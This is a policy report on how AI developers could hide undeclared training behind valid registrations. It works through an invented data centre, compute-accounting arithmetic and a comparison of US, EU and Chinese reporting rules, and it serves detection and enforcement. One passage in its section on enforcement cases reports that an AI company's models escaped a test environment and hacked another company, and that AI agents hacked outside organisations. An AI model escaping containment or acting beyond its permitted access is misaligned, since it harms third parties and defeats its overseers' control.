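# Registrations and licences used as cover for undeclared AI training: concealment, detection and enforcement

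## How a valid registration can hide activity it does not cover

Some governments now require AI companies to report on their largest systems, and researchers have also proposed licences for individual models and inspections of data centres. These schemes share a weakness with older ones in fields such as nuclear energy, medicine and fishing. A company can hold a genuine registration, keep its paperwork in order and still do more than the registration covers. Its equipment, electricity bills and staff all have a lawful explanation, so the extra work can pass as part of what it has registered. An inspector already knows where the site is and roughly what equipment it holds, but will find it harder to judge whether the company trains only the AI models it has declared.

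### Terms

A registration is an entry that a regulator requires for a company, site or model. It records facts, such as who owns a data centre and how many chips it holds, but does not itself approve anything. A licence is permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids, within stated limits. The scope of either is the activity, quantity, place, time and user it covers. Declared activity is what an operator has reported to the regulator, and undeclared activity is what it should have reported but did not. Much computing is neither, because no rule requires anyone to report it.

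An AI model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces from a given input. A training run is the computation that sets or changes those numbers. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answers. Both run on accelerators, chips built for AI computation, of which the data-centre graphics processor (GPU) is the best known. A workload is one or more computing jobs running on a cluster of these chips, and a compute provider is a company that rents out accelerators.

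AI laws measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single addition or multiplication on numbers that may have fractional parts. The count is the total used in training, regardless of how fast the chips work. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training of the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP.

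### An invented operator

Larkfield is an invented company with one data centre. Its registration lists 20,000 accelerators and declares that they are used for inference and to train one model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors observe the site for 90 days. The declared model is a little smaller than the largest of 2024. The site is well within what *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls large-scale, which is thousands of high-end chips working for several months.

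Larkfield may be entirely honest. To be useful, an inspection method must be able to confirm this, as well as detect dishonesty.

### Five kinds of excess

Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, organisations that own or use large amounts of AI computing power declare in confidence which clusters they own and what they do with them, and a verifier checks that the declarations are correct and complete. Their working paper, which had not been formally peer reviewed, deals mainly with treaties between states, but a national inspector has to make the same two checks. Larkfield's registration could fail these checks in five ways.

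Larkfield could spend far more than 8 × 10^24 FLOP on the declared model, or keep training it after the declared run had ended. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing the most capable AI models, covers this under "unsanctioned development", in which a developer trains above a reporting threshold, mainly by understating the compute it plans to use. Structuring is a similar tactic, in which a developer divides one reportable activity into parts that each fall below the threshold. The proposal would allow a regulator to license runs near the threshold as well, so that a developer gains less by splitting one run between two cloud orders.

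It is harder to detect when an operator misstates the kind of work its chips do, because the declared quantities can all be correct. Suppose Larkfield is training a second model on some of the accelerators it lists under inference. The number of chips and the hours they run still match the registration. Baker and colleagues therefore want the verifier to test separately whether declared training, declared inference and declared non-AI computing were what the operator called them.

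The extra activity may also take place in an undeclared part of a declared site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) distinguishes unreported chips in declared server rooms, chips in areas that supposedly hold none, and chips in secret rooms. Larkfield would have more than 20,000 accelerators at an address where everybody expects to find them. This is a problem for an inspector who works from totals, because any estimate of what the site could have computed starts from the number of chips in it.

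A registration can also conceal who is really using the compute. It may name Larkfield, or one of Larkfield's customers, while somebody else decides what to train and takes the finished model away. Baker and colleagues treat this as a problem of attributing a violation to either the compute provider or the party renting from it. They suggest requiring providers to report violations. A provider can reasonably be expected to notice a violation on its own machines sooner than an outside verifier would, so a report would suggest that the customer is responsible, and a failure to report would suggest that the provider is. But a provider that rents out whole machines may see little of its customers' work, which would make its failure to report weaker evidence against it.

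Finally, an operator may keep to its registration only while it is being checked. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest company might recognise a test of its public AI product and fake the result, though they say recognising a test may be difficult. The 2023 paper raises the possibility that an operator could move chips during an inspection to areas the inspectors will not visit again. Such timing is mainly a way to hide activity outside the registration, so an inspector who finds it should expect extra training, extra chips or an undisclosed user.

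One scheme can combine several of these methods. Baker and colleagues point out that a modest amount of unaccounted computing at declared sites, added to a modest amount at undeclared sites, could make up a large violation that checks on either kind of site would miss on their own. They suggest leaving a buffer by setting the threshold for each check at, say, half of the amount that matters overall.

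Open rule-breaking is a separate matter. A company might truthfully declare that it has released a model and hope that nobody notices the missing approval. Finding that out requires careful reading but no investigation.

### How an unregistered site differs

Wasil and colleagues distinguish unauthorised data centres from unauthorised training runs at known ones. Most of their methods that don't require site access are suited to finding unreported data centres. Infrared satellite images can show a data centre's heat, and grid data can show its power use. Customs records can show its chip imports, and bank records can show the payments for them. One reliable detection is nearly enough to establish that the data centre is unauthorised, because a site of that size should have been registered.

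Chip imports, power use day and night, and heat can't show whether Larkfield is doing unauthorised training, because the company's declared work would produce all three. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge in a note to one of their diagrams that chips would probably have to keep logs of their activity for visits to data centres to reveal unauthorised training.

*Certified Safe* is less concerned. It describes undetected large-scale training as "quite difficult" and the whole challenge as "shallow", on the grounds that only a few data centres can do such work, that they already have to report their locations, and that auditors can visit them. This is a good argument about secret data centres but a much weaker one about Larkfield, which has reported its location and would welcome auditors, because knowing where a cluster is does not show what it computes.

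### Why registration can lower suspicion

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the effect easy to state:

odds of a violation after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if there is a violation ÷ probability of the evidence if there is none)

Heavy, round-the-clock power use at an ordinary warehouse can be strong evidence of an undeclared cluster. If it were, for illustration, 50 times more likely with such a cluster than without one, seeing it would multiply the odds of a cluster by 50. At Larkfield, the inspector would see heavy power use whether or not the site was hiding undeclared activity. Because it is about equally likely in both cases, it barely changes the odds. The registration provides an innocent explanation for the same signs that would expose an unregistered site.

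Mixed records also make undeclared training harder to detect. Larkfield has one power supply, one set of purchase orders and one staff rota for everything it does, so undeclared training appears only as a fraction of a large and lawful total. If the inspector's estimate of that total is uncertain by 5 per cent, the work of about 1,000 of the 20,000 accelerators falls within the margin of error. A separate, unregistered cluster of 1,000 accelerators would have no larger lawful operation to mask it. Wasil and colleagues make a similar point about energy monitoring, which may reveal only large violations when the monitoring is coarse.

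Registration may also shift inspectors' attention to firms that never registered. This is a conjecture about how inspectorates behave, and one with a large budget might avoid the problem. But if it happens, it weakens enforcement. Baker and colleagues argue, in a slightly different setting, that a rational violator picks the route with the lowest risk of discovery, so the chance of catching it is roughly that of the weakest check. Suppose inspectors would find a secret data centre with probability 0.9 and undeclared training at a registered one with probability 0.4. A violator free to choose would use the registered centre and be caught 40 per cent of the time. If moving staff to the hunt for secret sites changed the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.3, that figure would fall to 30 per cent.

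A Chinese case shows how an acceptable business label can hide large-scale computing, though it involved cryptocurrency mining (computation that earns digital coins) and not AI. ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that Xiao Yi, then party secretary of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, promoted a local company as a "big data" and "cloud computing" business while knowing that it was a mining operation. The company ran about 160,000 machines a day and, according to Shen's *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison*, used a tenth of Fuzhou's electricity. A court in Hangzhou sentenced Xiao to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power, according to Caixin's *Ex-Provincial Official Gets Life for Bribery and Aiding Crypto Mining* (2023). That much electricity use would have been hard to miss, but a data business was a plausible explanation for it. Still, the city's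 most powerful official was protecting the company, so it is unclear how long the label would have worked without him.

### Why registration can also raise the risk of discovery

Unlike an unregistered operator, a company that registers puts figures on file that others can compare with its chip purchases, power use and later statements. It may also have to admit inspectors, and refusing them would count against it. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can presume a violation from a failure to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and that the rules can make the refusal itself an offence.

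The developer also becomes liable for what it says. California's law on frontier AI, in force since 1 January 2026, allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer makes materially false statements about its compliance (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). A large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The law's protection for employees who report risks may well worry a dishonest developer more than the fine.

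A company's correspondence with a regulator can let outsiders check its public statements, as happened in a dispute over power equipment at an AI data centre. Elon Musk's company xAI had acknowledged running 27 gas turbines without permits for its Colossus 2 site in Tennessee. Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* put the number installed at 59, based on correspondence between xAI's consultants and Mississippi's environmental regulator that Reuters obtained through a public records request. xAI and the regulator both say the turbines are exempt as temporary, mobile equipment, but whether they broke any law is unresolved. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reported that xAI's owner, SpaceX, had failed to have the case thrown out, and it continues.

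On balance, registration probably helps inspectors, but only if someone checks the entries against a measurement the operator does not control. If the regulator only files the entries, the operator gains a respectable explanation for its activity with little risk of being caught.

### No proven AI case so far

News searches through November 2026 found no proven case of an AI developer using a registration to hide training. The closest enforcement actions, as reported, concern hacking by AI systems, not undeclared training. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the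 public* (2026). It also alleges that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the full extent of its violations, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident. In Europe, the first enforcement test of the EU's AI Act is an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

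The absence of a case is weak evidence that nobody has used a valid registration to hide AI training it does not cover, because the laws are new and successful concealment would not lead to a case.

The evidence on detection therefore comes from two other places, the first of which is technical testing. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tried to pick out training runs behind a declared inference workload using only a data centre's power use. Their method caught at least 96 per cent of the runs when the operator made no effort to hide them, with a false-alarm rate (the share of lawful cases wrongly flagged) of 1 per cent. The power data were simulated, so these figures show how well the test performs under assumed conditions and do not measure how often real operators cheat. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) pursues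 the same aim with readings from the chips.

The other source is the record of regulators in nuclear safeguards (the accounting and inspection by which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use), vehicle emissions, controlled drugs, fisheries and chip exports. These cases involved real operators with money or weapons at stake. But they hid uranium, exhaust gas, pills, fish or hardware, so an inspector of AI training has to ask each time whether computation would have left a comparable trace.

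## What AI registrations record about training

Larkfield's invented registration lists 20,000 accelerators and one training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP. No AI law in force or about to take effect in the United States or the EU would require a company to file both figures. New York registers companies, California requires documents about released models, and the EU requires a notice for each very large model. An inspector first has to work out what a registration covers, because an operator can contradict a figure only if it had to report one.

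A reader can quickly review any of these documents by checking which of the five parts of its scope (activity, quantity, place, time and user) are blank.

### New York's disclosure statement

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register by that day through a portal the state opened on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the scheme. To register, a company sets up access to the portal, confirms that its representative may act for it, and submits a disclosure statement, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

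The statute requires only a few details in the statement. Under the section reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a developer must give every name it does business under, its main address and its offices in New York state, its larger owners, and three contacts. A privately held company must name everyone who holds a stake of 5 per cent or more, or who held one in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50 per cent.

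Most of the five parts are blank. The statement lists owners, who may not be the people deciding what to train, but not customers. It gives office addresses, so a data centre in Tennessee would not appear. It does not include training dates, a list of models, the number of chips or the amount of compute in FLOP.

A developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes ownership or the reported information changes materially. A new training run changes none of that information. If Larkfield were big enough to need a statement, it could start training a second and a third model and the statement would still be accurate. An inspector who compared the statement with the site would find no discrepancy, because the statement contains no information that can be checked there.

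DIGIT may be able to fill some of these gaps. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office" and lets the office consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. Read broadly, these provisions would let the office add chip counts or planned training runs to the form. A developer could object that the Act's examples, such as information after an incident and copies of safety frameworks, are very different from an inventory of hardware.

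### The other New York documents

A large developer also has to publish a safety framework, which describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The ten topics it must cover include the protection of unreleased model weights (the parameters that training produces) but not compute. When a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report with the release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments, but they don't have to say when, where or with how much compute they trained the model.

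The framework can still matter to an inspector, because the Act requires large developers to follow their frameworks. If a developer has promised to assess every large run before starting it, a hidden run without an assessment would break that promise. The developer's commitments may therefore limit training in a way the disclosure statement does not, but their usefulness depends on how specific they are.

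The summaries that large developers send to DIGIT every three months are more promising. They cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developers' internal use of their models. The department wants them within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review. A summary could be the first official record of a model that the company has never released. But the summaries cover risks from use, so developers need not include a model that is still in training. The Act also exempts the summaries from public-records requests, so outsiders could not compare them with a company's public statements in the way Reuters did with the correspondence about xAI's turbines.

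The fullest account of a developer's training compute may stay inside the company. National Law Review advises developers to write a "coverage memorandum" recording their computing assumptions, their affiliates' revenue and their connections to New York. A company that decided it was below the threshold would show its calculations there. The memorandum is a lawyer's recommendation, not part of the registration, so an inspector would need separate powers to obtain it.

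New York's new testing centre at Binghamton University won't close the gap either. Its researchers will examine advanced AI systems independently, but according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, they can study only what companies disclose publicly. So they can't examine unreleased models.

### Who has to register in New York

Only large frontier developers have to register and file the disclosure statement. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. It is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

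The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. A developer that used 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 4 × 10^25 to improve it would reach 1.1 × 10^26, above the threshold. Developers therefore cannot exclude later training by calling it a separate project.

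But the count applies to one model at a time. Two unrelated models trained with 7 × 10^25 operations each use 1.4 × 10^26 in total, and neither is a frontier model. An inspector who finds a second run may therefore have to establish whether it produced a new model or modified the old one. The Act does not define a material modification, but it requires large developers to publish how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. The inspector can at least hold the company to its own test.

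A company counts as a frontier developer once it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold, so the duty can begin well before the run reaches that total. Proving intent would take planning documents or witnesses. The revenue test uses past revenue, which leaves out a start-up with plenty of investment and few sales. Such a company could train a model far above 10^26 operations without filing a disclosure statement, though it would still have to report serious incidents and publish a basic transparency report on release. The Act also exempts Empire AI, the state's computing partnership, and academic research at accredited New York universities.

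Larkfield's declared model used 8 per cent of the training compute at which New York law treats a model as a frontier model. The company could use twelve times the compute it declared and still be below that threshold.

### California and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires no registration, but it uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as New York's law. The two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so they leave out the same facts about training. California developers send their quarterly summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They can specify another reasonable schedule without the approval that New York's office must give.

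An older California law requires developers of generative AI to publicly post documentation about the data they used for training. This helps an inspector find out what went into a released model, but it doesn't show how much computing the developer used or what else it was training.

In both states, a company has to publish a transparency report on a model only if it deploys the model. The laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly to develop or evaluate it. A company that trains a model and keeps it for its own engineers therefore never has to publish a report on it. This gap is odd because the laws' definition of catastrophic risk covers developing and storing a model as well as deploying it. The same wording appears in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

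Illinois's governor signed that Act, also known as SB 315, on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2027, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. The duties on safety frameworks and audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Throughout 2027, Illinois officials will therefore know who the large developers are but have no framework to hold them to under state law. The transparency report seems to have the familiar contents. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists release date, languages, kinds of output, uses and restrictions.

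Illinois requires an annual audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other states does, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. A shared standard means an inspector gains little by comparing a company's papers from different states.

### The European notification

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or the provider knowing that it will. The notice must include the information needed to show that the condition is met.

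A provider's two weeks to notify can start before a training run crosses the threshold, if the provider already knows that it will. Suppose a provider plans a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, spread evenly over 90 days. The run passes 10^25 FLOP after about 22 days, and if the two weeks started then, the provider would have until about day 36 to notify. But it knew the planned total from the start, so its two weeks should run from then. The Act's recitals explain that training on this scale involves allocating computing resources ahead of time, so a provider can know before the run is finished that the model will cross the threshold.

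European officials can also obtain more information about training than American officials can. A provider must keep technical documentation that includes the training time and the computational resources used, such as the number of FLOP, and must give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. This documentation is the closest current equivalent to Larkfield's declared figure, but it has no inventory of the provider's chips, so it can't show what other work the same cluster might have done.

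Larkfield's 8 × 10^24 FLOP is 80 per cent of the European threshold, so an overrun of more than a quarter would create a duty to notify if Larkfield meant to sell the model in Europe. If it didn't, the duty would be less clear. The Act's duties fall on providers that place models on the EU market, and its recitals exclude models used purely for internal processes, provided that they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A provider can therefore have a correct notice on file for one model while training another that it has no plans to sell.

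### The American order that covered clusters

For a little over a year, the US federal government had a broader scheme. In Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing models with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The companies had to report planned and ongoing training, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests.

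The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted if it was in a single data centre, had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed would take about 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the level of a leading data-centre GPU in 2023. Larkfield's 20,000 chips would have reached a fifth of the threshold, so the order would not have required a report.

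For the largest operators, though, the government would have held reports on both training and hardware, and could have compared them to see whether the hardware was capable of much more than the reported training. None of the later laws described here allows that comparison. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly but never finalised it, and President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

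### China's filings

China's filing rules apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Under 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, a provider must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of starting its service. The filing includes the provider's name, the form of service, the field of use, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. Measures issued in 2023 extended the filing requirement to generative AI services offered to the public, which in practice need the regulator's clearance before they launch.

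Neither set of rules has a compute threshold or lists training compute among the required information. But applicants for generative AI services submit longer documents, which the regulator does not publish. These may well describe the hardware used for training, so Chinese officials may receive the compute figure in some cases. A company that trains a model but offers no service to the public has no reason to file under these rules.

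### The regimes compared

| Regime | Unit | Trigger | Timing | Training facts | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Company | Model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | By 1 January 2027; renewal every two years | None in the disclosure statement | DIGIT, which publishes a list of filers |
| California, SB 53 | No registration; reports on released models | Model above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | At release; risk summaries every three months | None; an older law covers training data | The public; Office of Emergency Services |
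| Illinois, SB 315 | Company | Being a large frontier developer | Statement on file from 1 January 2027 | None among the listed contents of the transparency report | State emergency management agency |
| EU AI Act | Model | Training above 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing the model will | Proof that the threshold is met; compute and training time on request | European Commission |
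| Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | Model and cluster | 10^26 operations; cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second | Continuing reports | Planned and current training; location and capacity of clusters | US Commerce Department |
| China | Public service | Ability to influence opinion or mobilise people | Around launch | No compute item in the published rules | Cyberspace Administration of China |

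### Which filings resemble a licence

Of these laws, only New York's plainly forbids development without a filing. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state, even in part, unless it has a current statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. Illinois comes close by requiring a current statement from large developers. California requires documents, the EU requires a notice and the executive order required reports, but a developer could start training under any of them without anyone's consent. China's clearance does grant permission, but to launch a service rather than to train a model.

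Even New York's rule is a weak licence. A developer meets the condition by filing true information and paying. The section contains no safety test and no stated power for the office to refuse a developer because of what it trains. Once filed, the statement covers all of the company's frontier models, whatever their size. By contrast, under the licensing scheme proposed in *Certified Safe*, a regulator would record the planned compute for a particular run, and exceeding it would be a breach.

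An inspector can prove a violation by showing only that a large developer did frontier development with no statement on file. A spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that fail to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Hidden training by a registered company is harder to bring under the law, because the inspector has to find some other breach, such as a false statement about risk or a departure from the company's own framework.

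### Companies, models or clusters

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean W. Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the largest AI developers as companies, with a trigger such as yearly spending on AI research and development. They argue that a compute threshold for individual models is becoming a poor guide to risk, partly because developers can now improve results by using more computing power when a model answers a question. They also argue that many of the dangers come from a company's security, research secrets and internal use of AI rather than from any single model. A spending trigger would also spare small developers.

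If the duty covers everything the company does, an inspector doesn't have to argue about whether a second run was a new model or a modification. Including affiliates, as the state laws do for revenue, makes it harder to escape the duty by splitting the work between subsidiaries. A list of owners might also help to expose a hidden user who owns part of the company. But a bare company registration would not reveal the other kinds of excess at Larkfield: an overrun, training described as inference, extra chips or work timed to avoid a visit. It might also leave out compute providers, which can host enormous training runs without developing any models.

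Ball and Ramakrishnan could fairly reply that this confuses who is covered with what they have to report. A law that covered companies could still require each of them to list its training runs and clusters. New York's law does not, but that is more a fault in the contents of its form than in the choice to cover companies.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, defends compute thresholds as a first filter for deciding which models need a closer look. Compute tends to rise with capability, developers can estimate it before training, so a threshold can be applied early, and outsiders can in principle verify it. If an entry gave a planned compute total and an end date, an inspector could check whether Larkfield had exceeded the total or kept training past the date. Registration helps less when a model has no entry, as would happen if Larkfield described the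 training run as inference. A threshold also gives developers a reason to structure their training to stay below it, and the figure on file comes from the developer, which has a motive to understate it.

Cluster registration lists hardware, as in the confidential declarations that Baker and colleagues propose. It is the best of the three at exposing unlisted chips, because an inspector can compare the number on file with the number in the building. The owner of a cluster is often not the company training on it, so the regulator can also compare their accounts, which may differ. Registration alone can't reveal what the chips are doing or for whom. It also covers a great deal of computing unrelated to large AI models, which adds costs for businesses and work for the regulator. None of the three units of registration shows what happens between visits unless the operator also has to keep records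 for those periods.

To help inspectors find undeclared training at a registered site, a single register should list both clusters and training runs, with each run tied to a cluster, a customer, and start and end dates. Company registration helps identify who is responsible, but by itself it is less informative than registration of clusters or runs. The invented entry for Larkfield comes close to this because it includes a chip count and a declared run, so an inspector can estimate how much training the site could have done and compare that with what the company declared.

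## Checking declared training against the computing power available

Compute accounting compares the work a cluster could have done with the work its operator declares. At Larkfield, an inspector would list the accelerators, estimate what they could have computed in 90 days, subtract the workloads the company can document, and ask about the remainder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a similar procedure, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, lets an outsider check it, and must show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

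Any undeclared training run uses accelerator-hours (one chip for one hour), which the operator must either leave unexplained or attribute to other work, so the inspector doesn't need to catch the run in progress.

### Two estimates of a training run

One estimate of training compute starts from the hardware:

training compute = accelerators × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most FLOP per second a chip can perform in theory, and utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the EU's Joint Research Centre, puts utilisation in language-model training at 20 to 60 per cent. Chips run below peak speed mainly because they have to wait for data from memory or for earlier steps to finish. The study shares its main title and one author with Heim and Koessler's paper.

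A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and roughly twice that with 8-bit numbers. The European Commission (2025) counts every operation equally in its guidelines for AI developers, whatever the number format. A register that lists chips but not number formats can therefore leave a site's capacity uncertain by about a factor of two.

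The other estimate starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The formula applies to a dense transformer, a common type of language model that uses all its parameters on every token. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the estimate includes only the parameters used.

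The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text, but the error is usually small. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. For that model, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count. If Larkfield's declared model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 13.3 trillion tokens, the formula gives 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the figure in its registration.

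### Larkfield's total

Suppose each of Larkfield's 20,000 accelerators has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at 40 per cent utilisation. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the site could perform:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The declared model accounts for about 13 per cent of this. The remaining 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP would be enough to train the same model nearly seven more times, or Llama 3.1 405B once. Larkfield also declares inference, so the remainder isn't evidence of cheating, but inference, research and idle time must together account for all of it.

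The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation:

| Assumed utilisation | Capacity over 90 days (FLOP) | Share explained by the declared model | Remainder (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7 × 10^25 | 17% | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 6.2 × 10^25 | 13% | 5.4 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 7.8 × 10^25 | 10% | 7.0 × 10^25 |

The remainder differs between the top and bottom rows by almost four times the compute used to train the declared model. An inspector can avoid some of this uncertainty by counting accelerator-hours instead of FLOP. Larkfield had 43.2 million accelerator-hours available whatever its utilisation, so the utilisation assumption matters only when the inspector converts declared work into hours. The declared training run would take 7.4 million accelerator-hours at 30 per cent utilisation, 5.6 million at 40 per cent and 4.4 million at 50 per cent.

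An operator hiding training has a reason to claim low utilisation, because its declared work then seems to need more hours. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest assuming that declared work ran efficiently, but this can make an honest company look guilty. If Larkfield achieved only 30 per cent utilisation and the inspector assumed 50, about 3 million hours of honest training would go unexplained. If Larkfield achieved 50 per cent and the inspector accepted a claim of 30, Larkfield would have the same 3 million hours free for an undeclared run of 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

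One proposal is to assume the best utilisation that operators achieve in practice, often around 50 per cent for training, and to offer technical help to those that fall short. That seems fair to a company with inefficient software, though a government may not want to improve the efficiency of a developer it is investigating.

### What Larkfield's other records must explain

At 40 per cent utilisation, the declared training run leaves about 37.6 million accelerator-hours. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, because the model's parameters don't change. Suppose Larkfield serves a model with 100 billion parameters, so each token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP. Larkfield would have to process about 270 trillion tokens, or 3 trillion a day, to fill the remaining hours with inference at 40 per cent utilisation. At 10 per cent utilisation, it would have to process about 68 trillion.

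Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can vary from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, hardware and software. A service may also have a good reason to run inefficiently, such as giving users faster answers.

Suppose Larkfield's logs show 68 trillion tokens. At 10 per cent utilisation, inference would account for all the remaining hours. At 40 per cent, it would account for only a quarter of them, and the other 28 million hours could have trained a model about the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The logs could be accurate in either case, so the inspector also needs evidence of how efficiently the service runs. Timing the served model on a few of Larkfield's chips would help, as long as the company did not slow it down for the test.

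Some of the remainder may be work that a developer doesn't have to count as training. The European Commission doesn't count evaluations, exploratory research that only teaches staff better methods, or failed experiments in producing synthetic data (training data made by AI models). It also doesn't count auxiliary models, such as those that score another model's answers during training. All of these use accelerator-hours, so an honest developer will have a remainder even if its training and inference records are perfect.

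In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a larger "parent" model. Under the Commission's approach, the developer need not add the parent's training compute to the new model's total. If an inspector asks only how much compute went into the declared model, Larkfield could answer correctly without mentioning that it had trained a much larger parent in the same building. The inspector should ask for a separate record of the parent.

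Developers may also report different totals for the same run because they follow different definitions. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. The Commission includes that compute unless the data are publicly accessible, and it counts rejected samples, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps ten must count the compute for all 100. A register should state which definition it uses so that these differences are not mistaken for concealment.

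Hardware failures probably explain only a small part of any gap between declared training and the computing power available. Failures interrupted the training of Llama 3 about every three hours but reduced utilisation by only an estimated 1 per cent. If Larkfield blamed failures for the loss of a tenth of its computing hours, an inspector should ask for repair records.

Larkfield does not have to explain every hour. If the rule covers runs above 10^25 FLOP, a run at 50 per cent utilisation would need at least 5.6 million accelerator-hours. Larkfield could rule out such a run by documenting a little over 87 per cent of its hours. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, it would have to document nearly 99 per cent. This reasoning works for a single site, but Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could share a large run. An inspector would have to add up the unexplained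 hours across all the clusters.

### When the estimates disagree

Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both estimates for each declared run. The two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 in a set of 23 models whose developers had published enough detail. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of up to about 2. The study treats a gap of more than a factor of 10 as evidence of non-compliance, and suggests that regulators who need more detail ask for the inputs behind each estimate.

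Allowing a tenfold gap is too generous in a case like Larkfield's. Suppose the company claimed that its whole cluster had worked on the declared model for 90 days. The hardware estimate would be 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the model estimate 8 × 10^24. The gap would be a factor of 7.8, within the limit, yet the unexplained computing would be enough to train the declared model nearly seven more times. Asking for the inputs as soon as the gap clearly exceeds a factor of 2 would be more sensible.

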